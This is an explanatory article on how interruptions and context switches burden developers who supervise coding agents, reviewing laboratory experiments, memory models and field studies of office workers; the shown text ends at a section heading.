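# The cost of context switching for people who supervise coding agents

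## What a context switch costs and why

A context switch is a move from one task to another that needs different information in mind. The term comes from computing, where a processor saves the exact state of one program before it loads another, and later continues the first from the same instruction. People can't save their state this way, so a programmer who returns to a half-finished task spends part of her time recovering what she was doing. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure this cost with experiments, observation, surveys and software logs. Coding agents are a newer source of context switches. These AI systems carry out programming tasks over many steps, editing files and running commands, and the person who supervises one has to switch to it whenever it finishes, stalls or needs an answer.

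Many context switches are interruptions, in which a person leaves a task before finishing it. An interruption is external if a message, a colleague or an agent prompts it, and a self-interruption if the person chooses to switch without such a prompt.

### A ten-minute interruption

Suppose a developer is tracking down a bug in billing code she wrote. Some invoices come out a cent too high, and she has begun to suspect that a rounding function runs twice when the customer has a discount. Meanwhile, a coding agent is replacing the login library in another part of the same product. At 10:00 the agent sends her a notification asking whether people who are already logged in should stay logged in after the change.

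She runs the test she just typed, glances at the result and turns to the agent's window. She no longer remembers exactly what she asked for, so she rereads her instruction, the agent's summary of its progress and two of the files it changed. Once she understands the question, she weighs the options and types an answer. She returns to the billing code, looks through the open files, reruns the test, works out what she was about to check, and makes her next change at 10:10.

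| Clock | Minutes | Interval | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:01 | 1 | Interruption lag | Finishes a step of her own work |
| 10:01–10:05 | 4 | Orientation time | Finds out what the agent is doing and why it asks |
| 10:05–10:07 | 2 | Handling time | Decides and answers |
| 10:07–10:10 | 3 | Resumption lag | Recovers her place in the billing code |

The minutes are illustrative. Two of the terms, interruption lag and resumption lag, come from a timeline in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003). The interruption lag runs from an alert about a second task to the start of that task, and the resumption lag runs from leaving the second task to resuming the first. In the paper's example, a telephone rings during a conversation, and the call is a single block in the middle of the timeline. With an agent, it is useful to divide that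 block in two, because the developer has to understand the agent's task and its current state before she can decide anything. Orientation time is the time she needs to understand them, and handling time is the time she then spends on the decision, answer or review.

The developer ran a test during the interruption lag, so part of that minute was progress on her own task. Altmann and Trafton's *Task Interruption* describes the resumption lag as the time one needs to "collect one's thoughts" and restart. It ends with the first action on the old task, but recovery may continue after that. *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2007) explains recovery as the piecemeal retrieval of a displaced mental context. If so, the developer may have recovered just enough by 10:10 to make one change. Researchers who work from code editor records cannot observe the resumption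 lag directly, so they use edit lag, the time between the start of a programming session and the first change to the code, as a stand-in.

### Two recoveries

The developer spent two of the ten minutes on the answer and seven recovering context (four to get into the agent's task and three to get back into their own).

Research from before coding agents mainly measured the return to the interrupted task. In a typical laboratory experiment, the interrupting task is a set of sums or a moving target to follow with the mouse. Anyone can start either one immediately, so orientation time is close to zero and the experimenter has no reason to record it.

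A developer who supervises agents must regularly orient herself in their tasks, which is probably a different kind of work from resuming her own. When she returns to the billing code, she recovers something she knew at 10:00, but she may never have known what she needs to know about the login code, because the agent chose the files, wrote the changes and ran into the obstacle that led to its question. She can recall her own instruction and whatever she read the last time she looked, but she has to learn the rest. Resumption lag is therefore a poor guide to orientation time, and a figure for "the cost of an interruption" taken from the older studies leaves out the time she spends on orientation. A person who has no task of her own and only moves from agent to agent has nothing to resume, but she still needs time to orient herself at every switch.

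The timeline also assumes that the developer's attention moves completely from one task to the next. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of short waits for AI agents, suggests instead that a person who turns away from a running agent has two things to monitor at once, because the agent may require her input at any moment. If so, some of the cost falls before 10:00, while the developer is debugging and partly watching the agent, and none of the four intervals includes it.

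### Goals that fade

Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002) gives a standard explanation of why the return takes time. Researchers still extend it, as Trafton and Harrison do in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (2023). Altmann and Trafton treat a goal, which they define as a mental representation of an intention to do something, as an ordinary memory that fades like any other. They assume that whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Earlier theories of problem solving had often assumed that people keep goals on a stack, like a program's function calls, so that when they finish the newest goal, the one beneath it is still intact.

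Activation, written *m*, depends on use. If *n* is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and *T* is the time since she formed it, then

$$m = \ln\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

While she concentrates on the goal, *n* rises quickly. When she suspends it, *n* stops rising but *T* keeps growing, so activation falls, steeply at first and then more slowly. Each quadrupling of *T* lowers activation by ln 2, or about 0.69, so an unused goal loses as much activation between 5 and 20 seconds as between 20 and 80.

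Other goals make matters worse. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competing goal the interference level, and a goal that sinks below it is less likely to come to mind than its competitor. Shakeri Hossein Abad, Karras and colleagues (2018), who apply the theory to programmers in *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects*, give the probability of recall as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma/s}}$$

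where γ is the distance of the goal above the interference level and *s* is the amount of random noise in activation. A goal exactly level with its strongest rival comes to mind half of the time. Set *s* to 0.3, the value in Altmann and Trafton's simulation, let the rival hold its level, and a single quadrupling of *T* cuts the probability to about 9 percent.

That calculation illustrates the model but does not predict what happens in an office. Altmann and Trafton fitted the model to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs and must repeatedly set one goal aside to clear smaller disks out of the way. New goals arise about every seven seconds. Trafton and colleagues note that the simple equation suits intervals of up to a few tens of seconds and that a fuller version may work better beyond that. An agent's question can easily keep a developer away from a task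 for longer than that.

In the model, a person can return to a goal that newer ones have displaced only with the help of a cue, which is something in view or in mind that is linked to the goal and increases its activation. The link forms when she attends to the cue and the goal at about the same time, and it must form before she suspends the goal. The cue must also be present when she returns. A failing test that was on the developer's screen at 10:00 and is still there at 10:07 meets both conditions. A summary that a tool writes while she is away meets them only to the extent that it mentions things she had in mind when she left. It may still be a good resumption cue in the wider sense of anything in view or on record that helps her recall where she was, but she will be reconstructing the goal more than remembering it.

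Researchers are interested in the interruption lag because it is the last chance to form a link. Trafton and colleagues expect people to use it either to fix in mind what they were about to do (for example, check whether the rounding runs twice) or to rehearse what they have just done. Encoding a goal takes an estimated one or two seconds, based on the Tower of Hanoi task, so even a short delay could help. If the developer can finish a step first, she may also reach a breakpoint, a moment between two units of work when she has little unfinished detail to hold in mind.

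The theory is less useful for the agent's task. It explains how the developer might recall why she delegated the login work, but not how she recovers the agent's reasons for changing a particular file, because she never formed a goal of her own about that file for a cue to revive.

### The problem state

A task like "fix the invoices" is easy to remember, but its working detail is harder. Salvucci, Taatgen and Borst distinguish the two in *Toward a Unified Theory of the Multitasking Continuum*. One representation tracks which task is under way, and another, the problem state, holds the intermediate information the task needs at that moment. They argue that Altmann and Trafton's account of fading applies to the problem state.

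The problem state is the one element of working memory that a person can use without delay. *Avoiding the problem state bottleneck by strategic use of the environment* (Borst, Buwalda and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of someone solving 3x − 5 = 10, who holds "3x = 15" in mind on the way to the answer. According to the paper, the problem state can hold only one chunk of information, so two tasks that both need it cannot use it at the same time. At each switch, the person has to move the old content to longer-term memory and later retrieve it, which takes time and sometimes fails.

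When the content is gone, a developer can restore it in three ways. She can try to recall what the test showed, run it again, or read a note she left. Borst and colleagues expect people to choose whichever way is fastest at that moment, even when a slower one is more reliable, so a developer who resumes quickly may be relying on a wrong memory.

The swap alone cannot account for three minutes, since Borst and colleagues estimate that storing one new chunk takes about 200 milliseconds. A programmer presumably takes longer to recover because she has many things to restore and has to read and rerun things to restore them.

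Salvucci and colleagues suppose that a person who had too little time to prepare keeps rehearsing the old problem state during the interrupting task. If so, a developer trying to remember her rounding theory while she reads login code will read more slowly, and the delay will be measured as orientation or handling time even though the billing bug caused it. Some tasks, however, need no problem state. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues give answering an email as an example and do not count a switch away from such a task as an interruption. By the same reasoning, an agent's call should disrupt a supervisor least when she is answering email.

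### What a programmer forgets

Theories based on puzzles and arithmetic don't specify what a programmer has to restore after a switch. In *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*, Parnin and Rugaber sort it into five kinds of memory, following Parnin's earlier review, *A Cognitive Neuroscience Perspective on Memory for Programming Tasks* (2010). The last column of the table applies this scheme to the developer with the billing bug.

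| Memory | What it holds | How it fails | In the billing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective | Intentions to act when some condition arises | The person misses the condition, or the reminder does not win her attention | She forgets to go back to the bug |
| Attentive | The few items in conscious focus | Focus breaks at a switch, or the task has too many items | She loses the lines she was comparing |
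| Associative | Automatic links between things that occur together | No link forms, or only a weak or partial one | She knows what a function does but not which file it is in |
| Episodic | Past events and their order | Details, sources or the sequence drop out | She cannot say which fixes she has already tried |
| Conceptual | Concepts that build up over repeated exposure | The concept has gone cold, or has not formed yet | She has to reread how discounts work |

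The scheme also gives a reason to expect that an agent's code is harder to get into than code the supervisor wrote herself. Parnin and Rugaber use unfamiliar code as their example of work that strains associative memory, because the programmer has to absorb new names, locations, relationships and conventions all at once, from text that looks much the same everywhere. The supervisor also has no episodic memory of writing the code, because the agent wrote it. She may also have had only one exposure to the code's concepts, which take several to form.

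Parnin and Rugaber describe a programmer who cannot continue a task until a teammate finishes something, and who must remember, perhaps much later, to resume the task. This takes prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something in the future. Someone waiting for an agent needs it too, although the agent can usually send a notification.

The framework is a classification and does not predict how many minutes any of these losses will delay a programmer. Its support comes partly from neuroscience and partly from programmers' existing habits for guarding against forgetting, such as writing TODO comments, leaving themselves notes, and deliberately leaving errors that keep the code from compiling until they return.

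### When agents call

An agent needs its supervisor when it requires permission for a step it may not take alone, such as deleting files or installing a package, when it has a question because the instructions left something open, or when its finished work needs review. A permission request can take seconds to handle, though the supervisor has to know enough about the task to judge whether the command is safe. Answering a question requires understanding some of the choices the agent has made so far, and reviewing finished work can require understanding most of them.

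An agent's run time is how long it works before it next needs a person. Run times are irregular because they depend on what happens during the work. The agent asks for permission when it needs a command the supervisor didn't allow beforehand. It discovers a gap in its instructions only when it reaches it. It finishes when the change needs no more editing and testing, and nobody knows at the start how many rounds that will take. When several agents run independently, two may need the supervisor in the same minute and then none for half an hour. An agent can also stall without alerting anyone, and the supervisor finds out only if she interrupts her own work to check.

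None of these triggers depends on what the supervisor is doing unless someone has designed it to. The developer's notification came at 10:00 because the agent had reached a certain line of login code. It would have come then whether she was concentrating on the rounding function or making coffee.

### What studies count as cost

Researchers have measured the cost of a switch by time, errors, stress, felt effort, and tasks that people never resume. These measures may not agree, and even time can be measured in several ways. One is the resumption lag, and another is the extra time the whole task takes, excluding the interruption itself. Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues instead use how long a task was suspended and how many further interruptions occurred during that period, because both should weaken recall. But a task may also be suspended for days because it is unimportant, in which case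 the long suspension does not indicate a costly switch.

Returning to a task faster can lead to more errors. If the developer trusts her memory and starts typing at once, her resumption lag is short, but she may repair the wrong function. Running the test again first lengthens the lag but makes a correct repair more likely. In a study that records only speed, the first approach would look better.

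Stress can rise even when a task takes no longer, because people can make up lost minutes by working faster or skipping a break. The effort people report depends on what they noticed. A developer can easily remember a notification that broke her train of thought, but she may not count it as an interruption when she chooses to glance at the agent's window and ends up reading for ten minutes. This is a reason to use surveys alongside task records, as Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues do.

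Abandoned tasks have no resumption lag, so an average over resumed tasks leaves them out. If the developer answers the agent, starts on something else and never goes back to the invoices, the average excludes the interruption that did the most damage. Counting every abandoned task as a loss would overstate the damage, since some were not worth finishing.

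## Laboratory experiments on interrupted work

Records of ordinary work rarely show whether interruptions slow people down, because the circumstances that slow the work also cause interruptions. If programmers finish fewer tasks on days when coding agents ask them many questions, the questions may have slowed them down. But a difficult task can both take longer and lead an agent to ask more, and a programmer who is stuck on her own work may check her agents more often.

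Experimenters can separate the effect of an interruption from the effects of skill and task difficulty by choosing at random whom to interrupt. The two groups will then, on average, be equally skilled and have equally hard tasks, so the interruption is the only systematic difference between them. Many experimenters have each participant work both with and without interruptions, so that they can compare the same person's performance in both conditions. Because people improve with practice and tire with time, careful experimenters also vary the order of the conditions, which is called counterbalancing.

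Because the experimenter designs the interruptions, laboratory experiments can't show how often people face such interruptions at work, or what they would do if they could put them off.

### Losing one's place in three seconds

An interruption of under three seconds can make some people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught 300 undergraduates to repeat seven short steps in the order of the letters in the word UNRAVEL. At each step, participants saw a letter and a digit on a screen and made one choice about them. At U they indicated whether a character was underlined or in italics, at N whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. After L they started again at U. The screen never showed which step came next, so they had to remember.

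Each step had its own pair of response keys, so the researchers could tell from any key press which step the participant thought she was on. This let them count sequence errors, in which she performed the wrong step, separately from wrong answers on the right step.

After a varying number of steps, six on average, a box replaced the display and the participant had to type a few characters into it. In the first experiment, 100 people typed four letters each time and another 100 typed four digits. In the second, 100 people typed two letters. Each person was interrupted about 40 times in half an hour.

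The four-character interruptions lasted 4.4 seconds on average. Participants made sequence errors on 5.8 percent of the first steps after an interruption and on 1.8 percent of the steps after that. The two-character interruptions lasted 2.8 seconds, and the rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. The effect was gone by the second step. The longer interruptions delayed the next response by only about 0.3 seconds, and the shorter ones had no measurable effect on speed. Participants also made no more wrong choices within a step they had correctly identified, which suggests that they still knew how to do each step but had lost track of which one was due.

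Without interruptions, participants skipped steps more often than they repeated them. Interruptions also shifted the balance of these sequence errors toward repeating the step just completed. A developer does similar work when she runs the commands of a database migration in order or makes the same change in nine files. If she glances at an agent's notification halfway through, she is more likely to run a command twice or miss one out than to mistype one. She can look at the edited files to see where she stopped, but she can't do this with a command that leaves no trace on the screen.

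Most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with long delays and no additional errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the displays in many of those experiments contained more information, so participants could take time to work out where they had been. In *Task Interruption*, for instance, Altmann and Trafton measured an average resumption lag of 3.8 seconds, twice the 1.9 seconds between uninterrupted actions. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment in which Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University found that people doing a seven-step computer task were slower on the next step even after a five-second interruption.

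The UNRAVEL experimenters asked anyone who scored above 90 percent in a block of trials to go faster, which may also have led to more errors and shorter delays. A code editor gives a programmer plenty of information for working out where she left off, so she can usually choose between resuming slowly and accurately and resuming quickly with more risk of error. She may choose the quicker way when several agents are waiting.

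The theory of fading goals implies that longer interruptions should do more harm, and in the two UNRAVEL experiments the longer interruptions did increase errors more. Interruptions of 4.4 seconds raised the rate of sequence errors by 4.0 percentage points, or about one extra error for every 25 interruptions. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds raised it by 2.3 points, or about one for every 43. This comparison between experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one, because people were not randomly assigned to longer or shorter interruptions.

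But fading alone cannot explain the errors, because the 2.8-second interruptions took about as long as an ordinary step, and participants rarely lost their place between ordinary steps. Altmann and colleagues propose that attention to the current step helps bring the next one to mind, and that even a brief shift of attention removes this help. If so, a notification can do harm even if the developer dismisses it at once, and much of the harm may not depend on how long she looks at it. Differences of a second or two are also a poor basis for estimating the effect of an agent's question, which may take several minutes.

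The experiments also don't show how difficult interruptions affect people, because typing four characters is easy whether they are letters or digits. Altmann and colleagues expected letters to be more disruptive, since touch-typing them would keep participants from holding a finger on a key to mark their place, but found no difference. Participants were also no more likely to lose their place at a hard step of the main task than at a simple one. Judging a letter's position in the alphabet took longer and produced more wrong answers than naming a color, but participants made similar numbers of sequence errors at both.

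### Faster work and more stress

The steps in these tasks last seconds, and office work usually gives people more freedom to adjust. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager who returns from vacation to a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails using a fact sheet. They completed one batch without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" in another room telephoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes, and participants had to respond immediately.

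In one interrupted batch, the questions were about the same subject as the emails, such as how many employees were in the department that day. In the other, they were about a different subject, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The researchers used all six orders of the three batches, so practice and fatigue should affect each condition equally. They subtracted the time spent on the interruptions from the total time.

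| Average | No interruptions | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.02 | 12.69 | 12.17 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

Participants spent about 10 percent less time on the emails when the supervisor kept interrupting them. Neither the number of spelling and typing mistakes nor a politeness score differed significantly. But participants reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort when interrupted. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time compensate by working faster and writing less.

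If the time an email takes is proportional to its length, shorter replies account for about two thirds of the time saved when the questions were on the same subject and a little under half when they were not. Participants probably also worked somewhat faster, but by less than the total time saved suggests.

Interrupted participants did not necessarily finish the inbox sooner. They saved two and a half minutes excluding the interruptions, but there were roughly ten of those, so the whole batch took longer if each lasted more than about 15 seconds. Subtracting the interruptions also removed any orientation time.

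The total time can also hide a resumption lag. Mark and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have slowed down right after each interruption and made up the time later. They could have checked this only by measuring working speed after each return. The finding is therefore compatible with the delays in the shorter laboratory tasks.

The subject of the questions did not significantly affect how long participants spent on the emails. In an earlier field study by Mark and others, people described interruptions on the subject of their current work as helpful. An agent's question about code the developer already has open may feel less disruptive for the same reason, but this experiment provides no evidence that she would return to work faster. However, the related questions in the experiment contained nothing that helped with the emails, whereas an agent working on the same code might tell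 the developer something useful.

The stress results come from participants' own ratings. Participants knew when they were being interrupted, so they may have rated those batches as more stressful partly because they expected them to be. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time, But Don't Affect Stress* (Marsh, 2010) contradicts the findings on both time and stress, reporting that interruptions lengthened the task but did not affect stress, pressure or flow. Whether people compensate by working faster probably depends on the task, because they can shorten an email without making it wrong but can't shorten a bug fix in the same way.

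### Twenty students and six interruptions

Ma, Huang and Leach (2024), in *Breaking the Flow*, studied programming directly. They recruited 20 computer science students aged 19 to 23, 17 of them undergraduates, for a two-hour session in a room that resembled an office. The students completed three C++ tasks, always in the same order.

The students first wrote the missing parts of a tic-tac-toe game, starting from a file of about 137 lines. They then did a code comprehension task with three small problems. For each problem, they read two solutions of fewer than 30 lines each and answered questions about what each would output and how its running time grows with the size of the input. The last task was code review, using a program of about 250 lines that maintains a self-balancing search tree. The students wrote tests for the program, then accepted or rejected seven proposed changes of up to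 four lines each. Two of the changes fixed existing errors and five introduced new ones.

One to three interruptions occurred at unpredictable moments during each task. Of the six interruptions used, four were pop-up messages of up to 100 words: an invitation to another experiment, a seminar advertisement, a request for times for a follow-up meeting, and a reminder about a survey. In the other two, a student visited to ask how the work was going, and a professor visited to ask about a later meeting. Participants did not know that the interruptions were part of the experiment.

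In the comprehension task, students took an estimated 164.5 seconds longer on a problem when either the invitation or the meeting request appeared than when nothing interrupted them. Ma and colleagues wrote both messages to look like they came from the professor in charge, and they conclude that pop-ups from a person with authority slow comprehension. The visits had no significant effect on time.

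They also compared interrupted and uninterrupted students on each problem. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if interruptions made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The uninterrupted times are calculated from the percentages in the paper. The plausible range extends two standard errors (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) above and below the estimate.

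| Problem | Difficulty | Uninterrupted time | Additional time | p-value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Number | Easy | about 161 s | 230.0 s | 0.0053 | 86 to 374 s |
| Majority Element | Easy | about 221 s | 89.5 s | 0.3522 | −98 to 277 s |
| Subarray Sum Equals K | Medium | about 260 s | 24.2 s | 0.6747 | −89 to 137 s |

Ma and colleagues infer that interruptions matter more on simple problems. The average delays follow that order, but the ranges are so wide that a two-minute delay on every problem would fit all three. The effect is significant on only one of the two easy problems, so the pattern could easily be due to chance in which students received which interruptions.

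In the review task, students who saw the seminar advertisement and also received a visit finished about 30 minutes sooner than those who saw the advertisement and had no visit. Among students without a visit, those who saw the advertisement worked about 26 minutes longer than those who saw the survey reminder. It's hard to believe that a pop-up or a short conversation could cause differences this large in a two-hour session with three tasks. Each student did the review only once, so these comparisons are between different people, and with 20 students spread over several combinations of interruptions, one or two slow reviewers could account for the differences.

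### What the 164.5 seconds contain

*Breaking the Flow* received a distinguished paper award at a major software engineering conference. Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, criticized it severely in *A paper to forget about* (Shape of Code, 2024). He says the paper uses an appropriate statistical method that most software researchers neglect, but omits many details a reader needs. He finds it unsurprising that a three-minute task takes longer when it is interrupted, and he takes the p-values for the three problems as a sign that the differences mean little.

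Jones's objection about time is largely right for the pop-ups. Ma and colleagues say they excluded the time students spent on visits, because nobody could work during one, but they mention no such exclusion for pop-ups. If they made none, the 164.5 seconds include reading the message, deciding what to do and, for the meeting request, filling in free times. The estimate would then combine handling time with resumption lag instead of measuring recovery alone. This would also undermine the contrast between pop-ups and visits, since visits might look harmless only because the researchers subtracted the time they took. Jones overlooks the exclusion when he argues that visits should obviously lengthen the task even more.

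However, he is too dismissive of the table. The p-value of 0.0053 for Single Number would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three problems, but so large a difference is hard to explain. Students who were not interrupted finished that problem in about 161 seconds, so someone who forgot everything just before the end and started over would lose about that much time. The estimated delay is 230 seconds, so some of it must have come from the interruption itself, from repeated interruptions, or from differences between the students.

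The timing of the pop-ups may account for part of it. Ma and colleagues made them appear at random moments, and a random moment is more likely to fall within a longer problem. If a student spends six minutes on one problem and three on another, a pop-up at a random point in those nine minutes is twice as likely to land in the longer one. The interrupted problems would then tend to be the slow ones even if the pop-ups had no effect. The paper does not describe the procedure precisely enough to establish whether this happened. Experimenters can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which problems to interrupt, or by triggering an interruption after a set amount of work, as the UNRAVEL experimenters did.

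One of the printed results also contains an error. For the meeting request, the paper gives a difference of 164.50 seconds, a standard error of 62.90 and a p-value of 0.0499. The difference is about 2.6 times the standard error, which should produce a p-value near 0.01. For a heart-rate result with nearly the same ratio, the paper gives 0.0098. The estimate for the invitation is also exactly 164.50 seconds, so the meeting-request figure may be a copying error. If its standard error and p-value are correct, the meeting request added roughly 125 seconds. That effect would still be barely significant, but the two identical figures should not count as confirming each other.

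The fixed order of the tasks is less of a problem here, because this comparison is within one task and the students received the three comprehension problems in random order. It matters more when comparing writing, comprehension and review, because students always reviewed code last, when they had grown used to the room and were perhaps tired.

This paper does not contain the finding, credited to it in some press reports, that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. Its problems took three or four minutes, so it could hardly have measured a recovery that long. The figure matches one in Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted* for how long programmers take to start editing code after they resume work. That figure comes from records of programming sessions, not from a comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted programmers.

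### Heart rates and questionnaires

Ma and colleagues also measured stress with a wristband that recorded the intervals between heartbeats, which tend to vary less under stress. They compared the 30 seconds before each interruption with the 30 seconds after it. Variability rose by 12.0 and 14.6 milliseconds on two standard measures, which would suggest that students were less stressed afterward. The increase was clearest for the visits.

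The students themselves, however, rated the visits 1.43 points more stressful than the pop-ups on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of this difference came from the professor's visit, which they rated significantly more stressful than every pop-up. Their ratings of the student's visit did not differ significantly from those of any pop-up.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The wristband measured a student before and after an interruption, while the questionnaire compared one interruption with another. A student might find the professor's visit unpleasant and still be calmer half a minute later than when she was struggling with the code. Heart-rate variability also changes with breathing and movement, so a change after a conversation may have nothing to do with stress. The ratings have a weakness too, because the paper's description of its surveys says that students rated the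 stress of the interruptions at the end, after learning that the interruptions were deliberate. The results section, however, refers to ratings after each task.

Students' heart rates also suggested less stress around interruptions during review than during writing. But the tasks came in a fixed order, so students may simply have relaxed as the session went on, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is a serious problem. Nine of the 20 students said they disliked the review task to some degree. Mark and colleagues had found higher reported stress in the interrupted batches, but they took no physiological measurements. It is therefore unclear from the two experiments whether reports of stress reflect a bodily response or mostly an opinion about being interrupted.

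### Notes and automatic cues

Altmann and Trafton found that cues available just before an interruption helped people to resume, as their theory predicts. DeLine and Parnin (2010) applied this idea to programming in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*. They surveyed 371 programmers about how they suspend and resume tasks and found that the programmers rely heavily on notes, which they keep in several media.

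The researchers then compared note-taking with two automatic cues in a controlled laboratory study. Both cues showed a programmer what she had been doing before the interruption. One summarized her activity as a whole, using the names of program elements such as functions. The other showed it in chronological order as snippets of code.

Programmers with either cue completed their tasks successfully twice as often as those who had only notes. The two cues performed similarly, but programmers strongly preferred the chronological one, so user preference alone is not enough to judge such tools. The cues differed in both their order and what they displayed, so programmers may have preferred seeing the sequence of events, seeing actual code, or both.

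A cue might help a programmer finish a task that she would otherwise have failed or abandoned, even if she spends longer reading before her first edit. The benefit of doubling the completion rate depends on the starting rate. An increase from 40 to 80 percent means four more finished tasks in every ten, while an increase from 10 to 20 percent means only one more.

Such a cue should be most useful to someone who supervises agents when she returns to her own code. A chronological list of an agent's edits may also be a good way to learn what the agent did, but a comparison of cues for resuming one's own work can't show how well it would serve that purpose.

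### From students to people who review agents' code

These experiments give good reason to believe that professionals, too, can lose their place after a very short interruption and resume better with suitable cues. Both effects depend on ordinary memory, and nothing suggests that training or experience removes them. The times measured in the experiments, however, may not hold for professionals. An experienced programmer recognizes patterns in code and so may have less to restore than a student, but she usually works on a much larger program and so has more to forget.

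Small programs also limit how much context a participant can lose. A student who forgets everything about two 30-line solutions can reread them in a few minutes. A reviewer who has spent an hour tracing an agent's change through a dozen files might need much longer to recover, so a delay measured on three-minute problems may greatly understate the reviewer's. Expressing the delay as a percentage of task time would not solve this. The increase for Single Number was 143 percent, and it is implausible that one pop-up would extend a one-hour review to nearly two and a half hours.

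Participants in these experiments also needed almost no time to orient themselves to the interruptions, whereas an agent may interrupt its supervisor with a request to review code. In *Breaking the Flow*, code review was the task that students left and returned to. Someone who supervises several agents may leave one review for another, and then have to recall the details of the first change after studying those of the second.

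For a reviewer, the most important outcome is whether she approves a faulty change. Ma and colleagues had students judge seven changes, five of them harmful, but the results they report for this task concern time, not whether interruptions led to worse judgments. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports a somewhat reassuring result from outside programming. An interruption did not make people's choices worse overall or change how they gathered information. The researchers suggest that people remembered part of what they had learned before the interruption and combined it with what they learned afterward. Partial memory may be enough for many decisions, but the safety of a code change can depend on a single detail that the reviewer has forgotten.

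Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate some harmful effects of interruptions. Participants in the UNRAVEL and email experiments had to respond at once, with no chance to finish a step or write a note, whereas a developer can often let an agent wait. Other experiments vary the timing of the interruption to measure how much such a delay helps. Participants also had at most a couple of hours to learn to cope with interruptions, while professionals have years. However, Mark and colleagues found higher stress after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, and they could not tell whether people would get used to it or the strain would build up over a longer period.

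## Shadowing, diaries and surveys of developers at work

Researchers have shadowed people at work, asked them to keep diaries and surveyed them to learn how often they switch tasks and how long they take to return to one. Writers often attribute the best-known figures about interruptions to this research: that a person needs 23 minutes and 15 seconds to recover from one, that a programmer needs 15 minutes, and that people lose 20 percent of their time to each additional project.

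### How each method counts switches

In shadowing, an observer with a stopwatch sits behind one person and notes the time whenever that person starts something new, such as opening a document or answering the phone. González and Mark used this method in *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004) because they expected diaries and end-of-day estimates to be disruptive and inaccurate. The observer saved most questions for the end of the day to avoid interrupting.

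Observers can't see what someone is thinking about. If a developer looks at her billing code while worrying about what an agent is doing to the login library, the observer records work on the billing code. González and Mark could not match about 16 percent of the events they recorded to any project. Observing each person also took three and a half days, work that Mark described to Calit2 (2011), a University of California research institute, as "quite labor-intensive". Samples are therefore small and come from one or two companies.

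In a diary study, people write down their own switches, so they can also record why they switched and how hard it was. But every entry interrupts their work, and they are likely to leave out brief switches, such as a three-second glance at a notification. The UNRAVEL experiments suggest that even such a glance can make someone lose their place.

Questionnaires can reach hundreds of developers cheaply, but they collect only what people remember and believe.

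The number of switches also depends on the unit counted. González and Mark recorded events, such as one telephone call or one continuous use of a computer, then grouped them into "working spheres", each with a common goal and its own people, resources and time frame. A developer who turns from her code to an email about the same bug starts a new event but stays in the same working sphere, so a change of working sphere is closer to a context switch. People spent about three minutes on an event and eleven and a half minutes at a stretch in a working sphere, so a count of events gives between three and four times as many switches as a count of working spheres.

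More recently, Mark told Capuano, a podcast host at the University of California, Irvine, that people now spend 47 seconds on one screen before they switch, down from about two and a half minutes in her first study. Time on one screen is an even smaller unit, and many of those switches may be between two windows that the same task requires.

### Eleven minutes at a time

González and Mark observed 14 people, four of them software developers, at a company that ran financial software for an investment firm. *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) added ten people from another team at the same company. *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) added another 12 at a company that provided software and consulting to medical practices. Because the three papers describe one growing sample, their similar results do not independently confirm one another.

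In the table, the last three figures for the full sample come from Mark (2008), in *The Challenges of Multitasking*, a set of slides.

| | 14 people | 24 people | 36 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Hours of observation | 477 | over 700 | over 920 |
| Average stretch in a working sphere | 11 min 28 s | 11 min 4 s | 10 min 29 s |
| Interrupted work resumed the same day | – | 77.2% | 81.9% |
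| Average time until return | – | 25 min 26 s | 23 min 15 s |
| Other working spheres before return | – | 2.26 | 1.92 |

Among the 24 people, 57 percent of stretches ended in an interruption. The original 14 had about 25 interruptions a day, roughly half of which they started themselves. Developers, analysts and managers did not differ significantly in how long they stayed in a working sphere, but with so few developers, only a large difference would have been detectable.

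Stretches of work that ended in an interruption lasted 12 minutes 40 seconds on average, while the others lasted 8 minutes 58 seconds. Mark and colleagues find this ironic because people seem more likely to be interrupted when they are most involved in their work. Chance alone could produce the same pattern, because a longer stretch leaves more time for an interruption to occur.

Some of the people the researchers observed said they forgot what they had been doing and worked on something else until they remembered. One said he sometimes repeated tests because he had forgotten which ones he had run. The researchers did not measure how much time people lost this way. When Gallup asked Mark how much switching reduced productivity, she said it must do so to some extent, but researchers did not know how much.

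### Twenty-three minutes and fifteen seconds

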